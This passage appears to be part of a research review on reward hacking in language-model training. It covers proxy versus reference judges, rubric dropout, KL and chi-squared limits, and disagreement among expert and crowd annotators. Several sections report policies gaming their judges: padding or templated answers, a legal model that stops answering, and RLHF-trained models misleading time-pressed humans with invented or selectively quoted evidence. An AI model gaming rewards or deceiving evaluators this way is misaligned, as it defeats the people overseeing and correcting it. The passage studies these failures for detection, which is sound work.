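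|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Trick X | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Trick Y | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The next table gives the average results of best-of-n selection, with ties broken at random.

| n | Loose copy: reference score | Loose copy: quality | Close copy: reference score | Close copy: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 100,000 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 7.9 | 2.2 |
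| 1,000,000 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 0.0 |

With the loose copy, selection finds X long before Y matters, the reference score drops, and the developer knows to stop. The close copy is a much better proxy at n = 1,000. But because it does not reward X, stronger selection finds only Y, and the reference score climbs to its maximum while quality falls to zero. The gap between the close copy and the reference is zero throughout. The absence of a gap therefore shows that the proxy matches the reference on the answers the policy has found so far, but does not show whether those answers are good.

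The late jump in the experiment is consistent with this. Liu and colleagues suggest that the policies discovered an effective strategy only after enough exploration. If so, a shorter run could have ended before anything looked suspicious.

It is less certain whether the proxies inherited the weakness from the reference. Distillation may have passed it on, and the evidence for this is that judges trained without distillation did not produce the same result. Alternatively, many language models may share the weakness, and distillation merely removed the proxies' own faults, as in the example. GPT-4.1 had no part in the training and overrated the same outputs, which favours the second explanation. Showing the successful outputs to the original Qwen models and to the judges trained without distillation would help distinguish the two. If those judges also gave the outputs high marks, the weakness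 did not come from copying. Under either explanation, the test for divergence from the reference would fail to detect the problem.

### Checking the reference with other judges

GPT-4.1 may not be a fully independent check, even though the benchmark used different prompts and a different way of judging. OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and the reference, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models from the same developer tend to make the same mistakes. Both models date from 2025, and newer judges may be harder to fool in this way.

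Judges from different developers can share errors too, as Zhou's panel did. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* points out that a shared error raises the panel's average without causing disagreement, so a penalty for disagreement, like the one Coste and colleagues used, can't catch it.

Judges may also share a fault because they follow the same instructions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) scored policies with three leading models from different families and found that even strong judges working from a rubric can favour answers that judges without the rubric consider worse overall. In such cases, the proxy and a stronger judge can agree on every rubric item and still both miss what the rubric leaves out.

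A critic delayed the decline for Kenton and colleagues, but a critic may also deceive the judge. When they weakened their judge, the critic routinely made up quotations, and the judge was easily swayed.

### When the reference is a person in a hurry

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether policies trained on proxies for human judgement would also deceive people. They distinguished the same three layers as a divergence test: an automatic reward for training, the verdicts of human evaluators with limited time, and actual correctness.

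In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter policy had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models, a general one trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena and one trained on people's verdicts for this task. In the programming task, the policy was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This imitated the evaluators, who mostly relied on a few simple tests. The reward was a good proxy by the usual standard, because its correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two evaluators.

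The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per answer, and 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes. They didn't know whether an answer came from the policy before or after training. They approved more of the answers produced after training, although the policies had hardly become more accurate.

| Task and proxy | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
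|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two answers is worse than chance. Carelessness does not explain the change, because the readers used their full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's answers (558 seconds, up from 540). When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly in a control experiment, accuracy improved and the false-positive rate rose much less.

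The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, so reading one in full within the three-minute limit would have required more than 1,200 words a minute. The evaluators therefore had to rely largely on the policy's argument and whatever they could find by skimming.

#### A challenge to the reading results

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the study's code and found that the reward models never saw the passage, so they could reward a plausible argument but had no way to check it. The policy saw only the opening of the passage during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of these shortened passages did not contain enough information to settle the question, so the policy could usually do little except guess and argue persuasively.

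Chandna and colleagues then reran the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy barely rose above chance, though it no longer fell as the reward increased. So the missing text explains most of the lack of improvement, but the original decline also depended on the older model or the prompts.

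Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws were part of the design, since real evaluators also work with limited information. Many do, but a policy that can't see the passage is a different problem from a judge who has no time to read it. The published paper did not mention either restriction.

The critique weakens the claim that standard training makes models misleading, but it does not invalidate the measurements of the human evaluators, who accepted more wrong answers even with access to the passage. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study or retrain the programming policy, though they found that about a third of its problem descriptions had been cut short. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but think the study probably exaggerates the size of the effect.

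### What reading the outputs can catch

Manual inspection worked for Liu and colleagues because the outputs that deceived the language models were obviously useless to a person. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few examples may be misled in the same way as the evaluators. The policies they trained wrote consistent arguments with invented or selectively quoted evidence. They also wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests.

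How many outputs a developer needs to read depends on how common the fault is and how easy it is to recognise. If a share s of outputs is faulty and a reader recognises a fraction d of the faulty ones, the chance of finding no faults in n random outputs is (1 − sd)ⁿ. If every output has an obvious fault, the reader will find it in the first one. If 3% of outputs are faulty, a reader who always recognises the fault has a 5% chance of finding nothing in 100 outputs. A reader who recognises only 35% of faulty outputs, as the evaluators did with the policy trained with the task-specific reward model, has a 35% chance of finding nothing in 100 outputs. That reader will also reject some good answers, which makes the real faults harder to identify.

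Besides random samples, readers can compare outputs from before and after a sudden jump in the reference score, which should show what changed. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the score accelerated sharply after 700 to 1,000 steps. Readers also need enough time and access to the source material to check an argument instead of judging how convincing it sounds.

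## Watching proxy and reference part during training in medicine, science and law

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the reference score rose along with the proxy score and gave no warning. In many other runs the two scores separate, and developers can see when by checking both at regular intervals. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) checked both every 20 training steps for medical and scientific questions. *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) logged both while training on legal questions and used them to calculate two warning measures, a rolling correlation and a "regret gap".

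### From a checklist to a reward

Medical and scientific questions rarely have a single answer that a program can check. Developers therefore often give the judge a rubric, or checklist, for each question. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

The training rubrics come from *RubricHub* (2026), a set of about 110,000 questions with automatically generated criteria. One medical rubric is for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Some of its 16 criteria concern facts, such as a peak between two and three years of age. Others concern wording or format, such as the exact phrase "ligament laxity", a numbered list of anatomical factors, and a brief answer.

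Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on these rubrics. The proxy was GPT-4o-mini, and the reference was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token. They tested the models on different questions, with 1,000 from HealthBench-Hard, a medical benchmark, and 368 from ResearchQA, a scientific one. Both judges used the same test rubrics, so any gap between their scores comes from how they apply the criteria.

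### The reference score falls in both subjects

In the medical run with the 8-billion-parameter model, both scores rose at first. The reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240. By step 600 it had fallen to about 28%, while the proxy score had risen to 72%. The gap between them had widened from 29 to 44 points. In the science run, the reference score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and then fell by 21.5 points, to about 46%.

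Yang and colleagues don't interpret the size of the gap, because a lenient proxy or a strict reference would produce a gap without any reward hacking. A fixed bias moves a whole curve up or down, so it can't make one curve fall while the other rises, but a bias that depends on style can. If the reference penalises headings and the policy writes more of them, the reference score will drop even if the content stays the same. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids part of this problem by planting known biases in the judge, so researchers know what the policy is exploiting.

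The science run is the stronger evidence. The medical decline is only about three points, and measuring it from the highest of 30 noisy scores exaggerates it. Late in the science run, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. All of them also hit the length limit, so cut-off content may account for some of the lost points.

### Hiding part of the checklist

*Rubric dropout* removes a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step but keeps at least three. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the training algorithm favours those that score above the group's average. The same criteria apply to all 16, since otherwise some would score higher by luck. Testing uses the full rubric.

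Dropping criteria at random is meant to make narrow tricks less reliable. Suppose two answers each lead their group by 4 points, one by meeting a single criterion worth 4 and the other by meeting four criteria worth 1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both answers lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation of the lead is 2 points for the first and 1 point for the second. The policy therefore gets a noisier signal from the narrow answer. Yang and colleagues offer this as motivation and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

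The table gives reference scores in per cent. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Model | Criteria dropped | Medical peak | Medical late | Science peak | Science late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | none | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| 8B | about 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| 8B | about 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | none | 27.9 | 23.2 | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| 4B | about 30% | 28.0 | 23.9 | 62.6 | 47.0 |
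| 4B | about 50% | 28.8 | 26.2 | 63.4 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | none | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.3 | 34.4 |
| 1.7B | about 30% | 20.1 | 18.0 | 53.6 | 36.8 |
| 1.7B | about 50% | 19.8 | 16.3 | 52.3 | 37.8 |

Dropout raised the late score in 11 of 12 comparisons and left it unchanged in the other. It mostly slowed the decline and did little to raise the peak. Stopping the ordinary 8B runs at their peaks would have given better models than the dropout runs produced late in training, but finding the peak requires the reference. The proxy could not have shown that dropout helped. At step 600, the proxy accepted 87.7% of the medical criteria without dropout and 87.1% with half the criteria dropped, while the reference accepted 48.7% and 52.3%.

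The medical gains may just be variation between runs. The largest, 3.0 points for the 4B model, comes from a setting that Yang and colleagues ran twice. The second run had a late score of 23.1%, just below the 23.2% without dropout. Almost every other result comes from a single run. The gains of 6 to 7 points for the 8B model in science are harder to attribute to chance.

Rubrics also contain redundant criteria. If three criteria express the same requirement, dropping each independently with 50% probability removes the requirement only 12.5% of the time. *Block dropout* groups similar criteria and drops them together, which removes the requirement half the time. This added between 0.8 and 2.8 points to the late score in six comparisons. The 2.8-point gain again comes from the 4B medical model, and comparing the earlier pair of runs instead gives a loss of 1.1 points.

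### A legal model that stopped answering

Sahoo and Shenk used a much cruder proxy, which counted three features of an answer and ignored whether it was right. They measured each feature in standard deviations from the starting model's average, capped it at three in either direction, and added them up:

proxy score = citations + 0.7 × legal jargon + 0.3 × length

The policy was Qwen3-8B, and the questions came from 16 yes-or-no tasks in LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests. The "true" reward, which was not used in training, was +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer.

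| On 320 test questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Right answers, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Right answers, out of those answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

On one question about a contract clause, the starting model replied only "Answer: Yes", which was correct. The trained model wrote 203 words about the clause without answering the question. The higher accuracy on answered questions is based on about 35 answers, too few to show that the model kept its legal ability.

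Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention and offer a proof that never answering is the best policy under such a proxy. The proof assumes that a policy can write equally long and lawyerly text whether or not it answers. Under that assumption, a long text that ends with an answer scores as well as one that doesn't, so the proxy gives a reason to avoid short answers but no reason to abstain.

The length limit is a simpler explanation. The instructions put the answer at the end, and the system cut off every text at 256 tokens. The proxy rewarded extra length up to about 308 words, which is more than fits within that limit. Texts grew from 136 tokens early in training to an average of 250 in the second half, leaving little room for a final answer. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would show whether it had learned to abstain or ran out of space. Sahoo and Shenk leave that test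 to future work.

### What the rolling correlation and the regret gap can miss

The *rolling correlation* is the correlation between proxy score and true reward over the latest 128 scored answers. Sahoo and Shenk expect it to be near 1 when the proxy is healthy and to drift towards zero or below when it is not. It ended at −0.020. If the true correlation were zero, a measurement from 128 independent answers would typically miss it by about 0.09, so −0.020 can't be distinguished from zero.

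The correlation also stayed near zero throughout training, so there was no relationship to weaken. Because a correlation ignores averages, it can miss a general decline. If every answer lost 0.3 points of quality, the correlation would not change.

The *regret gap* does compare averages. It subtracts the expected rise in the proxy score from the actual one:

regret gap = rise in proxy score − α × rise in true reward

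The constant α is the slope that best predicts the proxy score from the true reward during the first 10% of training. The gap is zero while that relationship holds. It ended at 1.097, so the proxy score had risen about 1.1 points more than the change in true reward would explain.

The measure assumes that proxy and true reward improve together during the warm-up. In this run, they didn't. The warm-up covered about 48 steps, and accuracy on 84 held-out questions was already falling:

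| Step | Proxy score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 0.500 |
| 30 | −0.342 | 0.440 |
| 45 | −0.088 | 0.333 |

A line through these three points has a slope of about −1.7. The paper doesn't give its own α, which it fitted to the true reward on training answers, but a negative α would make the gap shrink when quality falls. Suppose the proxy score later rises by 1 and quality falls by 0.3. The gap is 1.3 with α = 1 but only 0.49 with α = −1.7, because a negative α implies that quality normally falls as the proxy score rises. A developer should therefore check the reference score during the warm-up before using it to set α.

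The true reward also hides most of the collapse, because not answering scores the same on average as guessing with a 50% chance of being right. On the test questions, the starting model was right 50% of the time and wrong 40%, for an average reward of 0.10. The trained model was right 7.2% of the time and wrong 3.7%, for an average of about 0.035. Accuracy fell by 43 points, but the true reward fell by less than 0.07. Tracking the share of questions answered would have revealed the problem immediately.

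*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a measure that needs no reference. The researchers showed the policy the rubric, collected its answers, and calculated how much less likely it was to write those answers without the rubric. A shrinking difference means the policy has absorbed the rubric. In four medical and science runs, this measure correlated with the reference score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of it.

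However, it can't reveal what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the stronger of two training judges, it kept improving to the end, but the three leading models preferred the trained policy (on 85.8% of prompts) only when they had the rubric, and preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they didn't. They rated the trained policy's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, and only 9% on errors and other things to avoid.

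### A safety limit based on correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) calls a score a proxy only if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns a lower true reward than the starting policy. In a traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short journeys when people drive normally. A system optimised for average speed blocked the motorway entrances, which kept motorway traffic fast but left the other cars waiting indefinitely.

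By this definition, the decline in Yang and colleagues' medical run counts as hacking only if the reference score fell below its starting level, not just below its peak. The legal score may not count as a proxy, because its correlation with the true reward was near zero from early on.

The theory also gives a guaranteed minimum for the true reward:

gain in true reward / σ_R ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy score / σ_P − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

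Here σ_R and σ_P are the standard deviations of the true reward and the proxy score under the starting policy. The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², measures how far the policy has moved. It is the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new policy's outputs, minus 1. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio. An output that has become 50 times as likely counts as 50 in the chi-squared average but as 3.9 in the KL average. The guarantee holds only if the new policy never produces an output that the starting policy could not have produced.

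Gans's three-answer example shows the difference. These are new calculations for best-of-n, using the exact probabilities of the three answers:

| n | True quality | Guaranteed quality | KL | χ² | Correlation among selected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.743 | 0.743 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.844 | 0.821 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| 16 | 0.762 | 0.762 | 1.01 | 3.88 | −1.00 |
| 64 | 0.537 | 0.522 | 2.45 | 25.5 | −1.00 |

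From n = 4 to n = 64, KL grows about fivefold and chi-squared about thirtyfold, because selection returns the rare answer C more often. The guarantee is very close to the true quality, but this is an easy case because there are only three possible answers.

The last column shows that a rolling correlation can also give a false alarm. Quality peaks at n = 4, but the correlation has already dropped from 0.88 to 0.26 because selection has removed most of the bad answers that the proxy could easily detect. At n = 16 the correlation is −1, although quality is still above its starting level.

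To use the formula, a developer needs to estimate r from reference scores for a sample of the starting policy's outputs. The guarantee covers only the reference score.

Laidlaw and colleagues train with a chi-squared penalty. For systems that act repeatedly, they apply it to the situations the system reaches as well as to its individual actions. This matters for a simulated insulin controller, where slightly smaller doses look harmless one at a time but eventually push blood sugar far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that answers once, the penalty is the same whether or not it includes situations.

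The benefit for language models was small. With a large reward model as the reference, the starting policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. Training with the best KL penalty gave 16.81 and with the best chi-squared penalty 16.94, but the difference between the two was smaller than the variation between the KL runs. The researchers did not train a policy directly on the reference because they found that strong enough optimisation could exploit it too.

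### When a KL limit fails

A KL limit can fail much more badly when the proxy makes rare, enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy score as true quality plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. With a heavy-tailed error, a policy can reach any average proxy score while keeping its KL divergence from the starting policy arbitrarily small.

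For example, suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. The policy then changes only in that outputs with an error above t occur with probability 10/t. These outputs alone add at least 10 points to the average proxy score.

| t | New probability of such outputs | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 |

The more extreme the error, the less often the policy has to produce it and the smaller the KL divergence becomes. If true quality is light-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much rarer, a KL divergence near zero leaves average quality almost unchanged. For normally distributed quality, a KL divergence of 0.0003 means the average can rise by at most 0.024 standard deviations. "Catastrophic" here means that optimisation does not improve true quality even though the proxy score rises greatly.

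A KL penalty works if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality. The best policy under a penalty of strength λ multiplies each output's old probability by a factor proportional to exp(proxy score / λ). Since the proxy score is quality plus error, this factor splits into exp(quality / λ) × exp(error / λ). If quality and error are independent, the error factor doesn't affect which levels of quality become more common, so average quality rises as λ falls. If quality is normally distributed with variance σ², its average is σ²/λ higher than under the old policy. The theorem as printed also allows exponential tails, but then the penalised score may have no maximum once λ is small.

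Independence is the harder condition to meet. In one of the paper's examples, quality has a standard deviation of 1. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but it occurs only when quality is between −1 and 1, where it has a standard deviation of 2. Very high proxy scores almost always come from mediocre outputs with a large error. As selection gets stronger, average quality approaches 1, not 0 as the paper states, because the selected outputs gather at the top of the −1 to 1 range. Quality still stops improving.

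Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. Heavy tails can't explain why proxy and reference parted in the medicine, science and law runs either, because rubric scores lie between 0 and 1 and the legal proxy could not exceed 6. A more likely cause is that errors depended on the kind of answer, with templates and padding earning undeserved credit.

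### Who wrote the references

HealthBench, the medical test, has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). Practitioners would probably accept criteria written by physicians, but in Yang and colleagues' experiment a language model judged whether each answer met them, and nobody compared its judgements with physicians'.

Physicians often disagree about such verdicts. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which usually two physicians judged whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences in how strict individual physicians were overall explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so replacing a few of them would change little. Missing information in the question more than doubled the odds of disagreement, so better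 questions could prevent some of it. These figures cover 34 general criteria, and agreement may differ on criteria written for a single conversation.

Experts had a smaller role in writing the science reference. In *ResearchQA*, Yifei, Chang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1-mini write the questions and criteria from survey articles in 75 fields, then asked 31 researchers, mostly doctoral students, to check a sample. The researchers thought 87% of the criteria each deserved at least a sentence in an answer. But they came from only eight fields, and nearly half worked on language processing, so scholars in the other fields had no part in the check. When choosing the better of two answers, experts agreed with each other 84% of the time, and the best automatic judge agreed with them 74% of the time. The criteria mainly test whether an answer covers certain points, so a scientist could reasonably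 prefer a shorter answer that scores lower.

In law, Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2023) asked professionals for tasks that were useful in practice or tested an interesting legal skill. The professionals created some of the tasks in *LegalBench* and adapted others from existing datasets. Many of the questions have settled answers. For instance, the US Supreme Court has ruled that a company's principal place of business is where its senior officers direct it. American lawyers would probably accept most of those answers, though the collection leans heavily towards American law.

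They might object more to the scoring that Sahoo and Shenk added. A lawyer who is unsure may be right not to answer yes or no, and scoring a missing answer as zero reflects that. But a careful explanation of why the law is unsettled gets the same zero as 200 words of padding cut short by the length limit.

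## When experts and crowdworkers prefer different answers

A divergence test might have given a different result if other people had written the criteria in HealthBench or the tasks in LegalBench. Measuring how much the choice of people matters requires data in which two groups labelled the same answers. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found two such datasets.

The larger dataset, MultiPref, has 10,461 pairs of answers from six language models. Two crowdworkers and two experts compared the answers in each pair. According to Jha, the experts were subject specialists who had passed a screening. The smaller dataset contains human votes on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). Its two groups of voters are the benchmark's creators and recruited experts, mostly graduate students, so no crowdworkers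 took part.

### How often the labels differ

The two experts on each MultiPref item disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time, which left about half the items without an expert majority. Jha therefore focused on items where the experts and the crowdworkers were each unanimous.

| | MultiPref | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Groups compared | experts and crowdworkers | authors and recruited experts |
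| Items with both groups unanimous | 2,885 | 246 |
| Groups give different labels | 23.6% | 30.5% |
| Groups name opposite winners | 9.2% | 8.5% |

The first percentage includes the second. In the other disagreements, one group called a tie and the other named a winner.

These figures alone don't show that experts and crowdworkers have different standards, because individuals disagree enough to produce some reversals by chance. Suppose that in both groups, four out of five people prefer answer A to answer B. Two experts then both choose A with probability 0.64 and both choose B with probability 0.04, and so do two crowdworkers. Both pairs are unanimous 0.68² = 46% of the time, and they choose opposite winners 2 × 0.64 × 0.04 = 5% of the time. The winner therefore reverses in 11% of the cases where both pairs are unanimous, even though the groups don't differ. Jha could have checked for this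 by regrouping the same four people into two mixed pairs, each with one expert and one crowdworker, and counting the reversals again, but the paper gives no such baseline.

The result depends heavily on the tie-breaking rule when it includes items on which a group was split. The last column shows how many of the six models change rank when Jha uses one group's labels instead of the other's.

| Label for a split group | Opposite winners | Models displaced |
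|---|---|---|
| Always a tie | 2.5% | 0 |
| B if anyone chose it, then tie, then A | 9.4% | 0 |
| A if anyone chose it, then tie, then B | 16.8% | 4 |
| A if anyone chose it, then B, then tie | 29.8% | 0 |

The 2.5% in the first row and the 9.2% above both count the same 265 or so items, first as a share of all 10,461 pairs and then as a share of 2,885. Every additional reversal involves a group that was split. Jha used the last rule for the main ranking and considers the change in ranking in the third row an artefact, because the labels favour B over A by 1.78 to 1 and the mirror-image rule doesn't change any model's position.

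Such disagreements are sometimes mistakes and sometimes matters of taste. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the MultiPref pairs on which annotators clearly disagreed, about 39% of the total. In a sample, length played a part in 38% of the disagreements, formatting in 20% and errors in the answers in only 14%. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), by contrast, experts agreed somewhat less often with the website's users than with each other, and the paper attributes the gap mostly to users missing factual errors.

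### Why the ranking stayed the same

Under the main rule, the six models in each dataset ranked in the same order whether Jha used the experts' labels or the crowdworkers'. Averaging partly cancels disagreements, as it does a judge's errors on individual prompts.

Switching from expert to crowd labels changed the models' win rates on MultiPref by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. By a rough calculation, random variation between items would produce shifts of about one point, so experts and crowdworkers probably do differ, though the quirks of individual annotators could explain part of the remaining variation.

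Two neighbouring models swap places if the difference between their shifts exceeds the gap between them. If the shifts are independent, that difference has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or about 2.6 points. If it is also normally distributed, the chance of a swap across a gap of g points is

Φ(−g / 2.6),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The actual gaps in MultiPref give these chances:

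| Gap in points | 11.1 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a swap | almost 0 | 13% | 14% | 38% | 17% |

Jha estimated what would happen on larger leaderboards by spreading more models evenly over the same range of about 20 points. K models form K − 1 neighbouring pairs. If each pair swaps independently with probability q, the chance that at least one model moves is 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ⁻¹.

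| Models | Gap in points | Chance that a given pair swaps | Chance that at least one model moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 | 6% | 0.28 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 20% | 0.86 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 34% | 0.9997 |

Adding models increases both the number of pairs that can swap and the chance that each one does.

Jha supports the extrapolation with a second estimate for six models. Resampling the MultiPref items changed the ranking 28% of the time, matching the formula. However, the match is partly a coincidence, because the formula assumes even gaps, whereas on the real leaderboard the closest pair alone had a 38% chance of swapping. With the real gaps, the formula gives about 62%. Resampling items also measures something different, because it keeps the same annotators and does not draw new shifts. Jha's advice that a six-model leaderboard is safe to report therefore looks too optimistic. The warning about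 larger leaderboards still holds, since even spacing makes a change of order least likely for a given range and number of models.

A model's rank may change by only one place, which hardly matters if its neighbour was a point away, but larger changes do occur. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes a leaderboard of 28 models based on judgements from 23,404 people in the US and UK. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came second among Britons aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those aged 55 and over. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so some of the movement is noise. The researchers work for Prolific, which recruits study participants and so benefits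 if developers decide they need more varied ones.

### Whose side the judges take

Developers often justify an LLM judge by reporting how often it agrees with humans. Jha tested whether this figure depends on which humans the judge is compared with, using three open-weight judges and a sample of 2,500 MultiPref pairs. Each judge evaluated every pair in both orders, and the table covers only the pairs on which it gave the same verdict both times.

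| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowd | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 (3.4 to 10.3) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 (2.2 to 8.2) |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 (0.8 to 6.7) |

All three judges agreed more with the crowd than with the experts. The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because Jha had chosen a different main measure in advance. That measure uses all the pairs and gives differences of only 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, with two of the three intervals touching zero. The second judge also missed the standard set in advance when Jha first ran it on half as many pairs (3.2 points, interval −1.2 to 7.3), and met it only after Jha enlarged the sample. Jha reports this openly, but collecting more data after a failed test makes a chance success more likely.

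Jha first attributed the lean to noise in the labels, which would make more consistent judges lean more. The table shows the opposite pattern. The first judge was the least consistent and leaned the most, so Jha withdrew the explanation. The paper calls this pattern the best available clue to the real cause, but the pattern rests on three judges and disappears under the measure chosen in advance, where the second judge leans the most. The judges may instead have learned crowd tastes from their training data, but Jha had no way to check this.

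Judges don't always agree more with crowdworkers than with experts. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared a judge's scores for 1,600 news summaries with ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers. The judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. Increasing the judge's size from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters raised its correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55 but barely changed its correlation with the crowdworkers. The experts' average ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's scores did.

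Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so they weren't answering at random. But their ratings depended mainly on the news article being summarised, which was the same for all 16 systems. Differences between the systems explained 27% of the variation in the experts' ratings and 1% in the crowd's, which is about what chance would produce. A developer could therefore find the crowd's ratings consistent on every check and still have a reference that doesn't distinguish between the systems. Expertise may not be what separates the two groups, since the experts had a second round in which they could see each other's scores and the crowdworkers did not.

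Results from two other papers also favour the experts. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found that two judges agreed more with experts than with crowdworkers on three of four criteria. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models matched the original human coders better than crowdworkers did on material from 11 of 14 research papers.

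### Answer order and output format

In Jha's experiment, swapping the order of the two answers had a much larger effect than changing the group of humans. The judges reversed their preference on 44.6%, 24.5% and 23.7% of pairs. As a remedy, Zheng and colleagues had proposed in 2023 to ask the judge twice, swapping the order the second time, and count a win only if both verdicts agree.

Position bias can favour either earlier or later answers. In *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026), judges compared up to four answers to each prompt in pairs, always seeing the earlier-listed answer first. On prompts with four answers, a DeepSeek judge picked the last-listed one 44.6% of the time and a Nemotron judge picked the first-listed one 67.5% of the time. An unbiased judge would pick each about 25% of the time.

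Output format also affected the verdicts. Jha asked one judge for the same verdicts in two formats, once inside a small block of structured text and once as a single digit. The two verdicts matched on only 47.2% of 500 pairs. The judge's preference moved from A to B on 146 pairs and from B to A on three, so the shift was systematic. When Jha supplied the surrounding structured text and read off the judge's most likely digit, agreement with the original verdicts rose to 94.6%, which shows that the surrounding text had changed the verdict.

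Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, traced a similar effect inside five open-weight models. Ratings and yes-or-no verdicts shared many of the same internal components but then passed through separate output stages, where the researchers locate the inconsistency. A developer who changes the judge's format partway through a divergence test could therefore see a gap appear even if the policy has not changed.

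### Crowd labels on privacy

People disagree about what an AI assistant may reveal, as well as about matters that may seem harmless, such as length and formatting. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, asked 599 people recruited through Prolific to judge messages that AI agents had drafted on a user's behalf. In one case, an agent asked a foundation for a grant and included the charity's bank balance. The annotators marked whether each message leaked sensitive information and whether it omitted something the task required.

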